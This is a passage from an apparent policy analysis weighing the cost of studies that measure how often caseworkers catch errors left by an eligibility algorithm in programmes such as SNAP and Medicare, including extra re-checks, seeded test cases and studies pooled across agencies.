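The value of *q* is easy to overestimate. If the agency would make the same change whatever the study found, the study adds nothing and *q* is zero. Separating the people who measure errors from those who set policy can also lower *q*. The National Governors Association says that USDA restricts how far a state's quality-control team may work with its SNAP policy team, which makes it harder for the state to respond to the causes of errors as they arise. This separation keeps the measurement independent, but it can delay the changes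 that would justify the cost.

The formula leaves out two benefits. The agency could correct the 51 or so missed errors that re-checkers would find during the study, although some of the harm might already have happened. If each correction were worth as much as preventing an error, the simple one-year break-even would fall from $45,000 to about $30,000. A reassuring result can also save money. If the study showed that caseworkers catch 95% of serious errors, the agency could cancel a planned retraining programme.

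### Spending the money on more review

The $4.5 million for the study could instead pay for 37,800 more re-checks. If the agency used them all on the riskiest 5% of acceptances, where one case in 175 contains a missed error, it would find and correct about 216 errors at $21,000 each. The study finds only 51, so choosing it leaves 165 more errors uncorrected this year. The study leads to more corrections overall only if its results produce more than 165 additional catches later, which would take less than two years at 100 a year.

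The critic's case is strong if the agency has a good risk score and sees little prospect of improving its ordinary reviews. Finding each missed error would cost about $54,000 with a score like the one in the SNAP simulation, but $294,000 with a useless score. An agency that has never re-checked a random sample doesn't know which of these it would pay.

Adding a second ordinary review looks even cheaper. A second caseworker could review all 49,000 of the riskiest acceptances for $490,000, at ten minutes and $10 a case. If second reviewers caught 37.5% of the errors that the first ones missed, as in the earlier example of easy and hard errors, they would catch 105 of the 280 in this group, at about $4,700 each. If they tended to miss the same errors as the first reviewers and caught only 5%, they would catch 14, at $35,000 each.

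To choose sensibly between full re-checks and second reviews, the agency needs to know how often second reviewers catch errors. It could plant 30 errors of the kind that caseworkers have missed before, and decide in advance to expand second reviews if reviewers catch at least five. If their true catch rate is 5%, the chance that they catch five or more is below 2%. If their true rate is 37.5%, the chance that they catch fewer than five is below 1%. The test would cost $18,000 if the agency already has 30 suitable errors on file. Spending $18,000 before committing $490,000 seems worthwhile even if the only goal is to correct errors.

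### Sharing a study among agencies

Agencies that can't afford a study alone could run one together. Suppose every jurisdiction in SNAP's quality-control system used an algorithm and had caseworkers review its decisions, and one decision in a thousand was a serious error. One jurisdiction's yearly quality-control sample would be far too small, but the samples from all 53 would contain about 46 serious errors, enough to estimate the share that caseworkers catch nationally to within 14 percentage points.

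A pooled rate may not describe any of the agencies that paid for it. If ten agencies like the one in the example shared the $4.5 million study, each would pay about $450,000, and they would learn their average capture rate to within 10 points. An average of 60% could come from five agencies at 75% and five at 45%. Each agency's estimate from its own tenth of the sample would have a margin of error of more than 30 points. Medicare's error measurement began with the same limitation. From 1996 to 2002, a sample of about 6,000 claims produced a national error rate but no rates for individual contractors or types of service. CMS enlarged the sample when it took over the measurement in 2003.

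Agencies could instead take turns, as states do in the CMS reviews of Medicaid, which cover each state's programme once every three years. On that schedule, a $4.5 million study would cost an average of $1.5 million a year. But a result could be nearly three years old before the next one was available, and the agency might have changed its algorithm in the meantime.

Sharing seeded cases seems more promising, because each agency can still measure its own capture rate. Suppose that, of the ten hours each seed takes, eight are needed to prepare and confirm it and two to insert it, answer questions and withdraw it. If ten agencies shared the preparation of 130 seeds, each would pay about $22,000 instead of $78,000. The agencies would need nearly identical rules, since a decision that is seriously wrong under one agency's policy may be correct under another's. They would also have to replace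 the seeds more often, because caseworkers in ten offices are more likely than those in one to tell others about a memorable case.

Agencies could also share risk scores, since a single agency with a few dozen known misses could hardly train a model to produce them alone. The model in the SNAP simulation was trained on the combined records of many states, and its code is public. It predicts errors that remained after a caseworker's decision, which is also what the invented agency wants to find among its acceptances.

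Agencies could also re-check each other's cases. Outsiders have less reason than colleagues to excuse a caseworker's mistake, and USDA's second reviews and Medicare's contractor already provide some of this independence. But outsiders would have to learn unfamiliar rules and would need access to confidential files. Agencies could pool their results without sharing those files. States upload their unemployment insurance results to the Department of Labor without claimants' names or Social Security numbers. To calculate a capture rate, each agency would need to send only the sampling weight, the algorithm's decision, the caseworker's action and the re-checker's verdict for each case.
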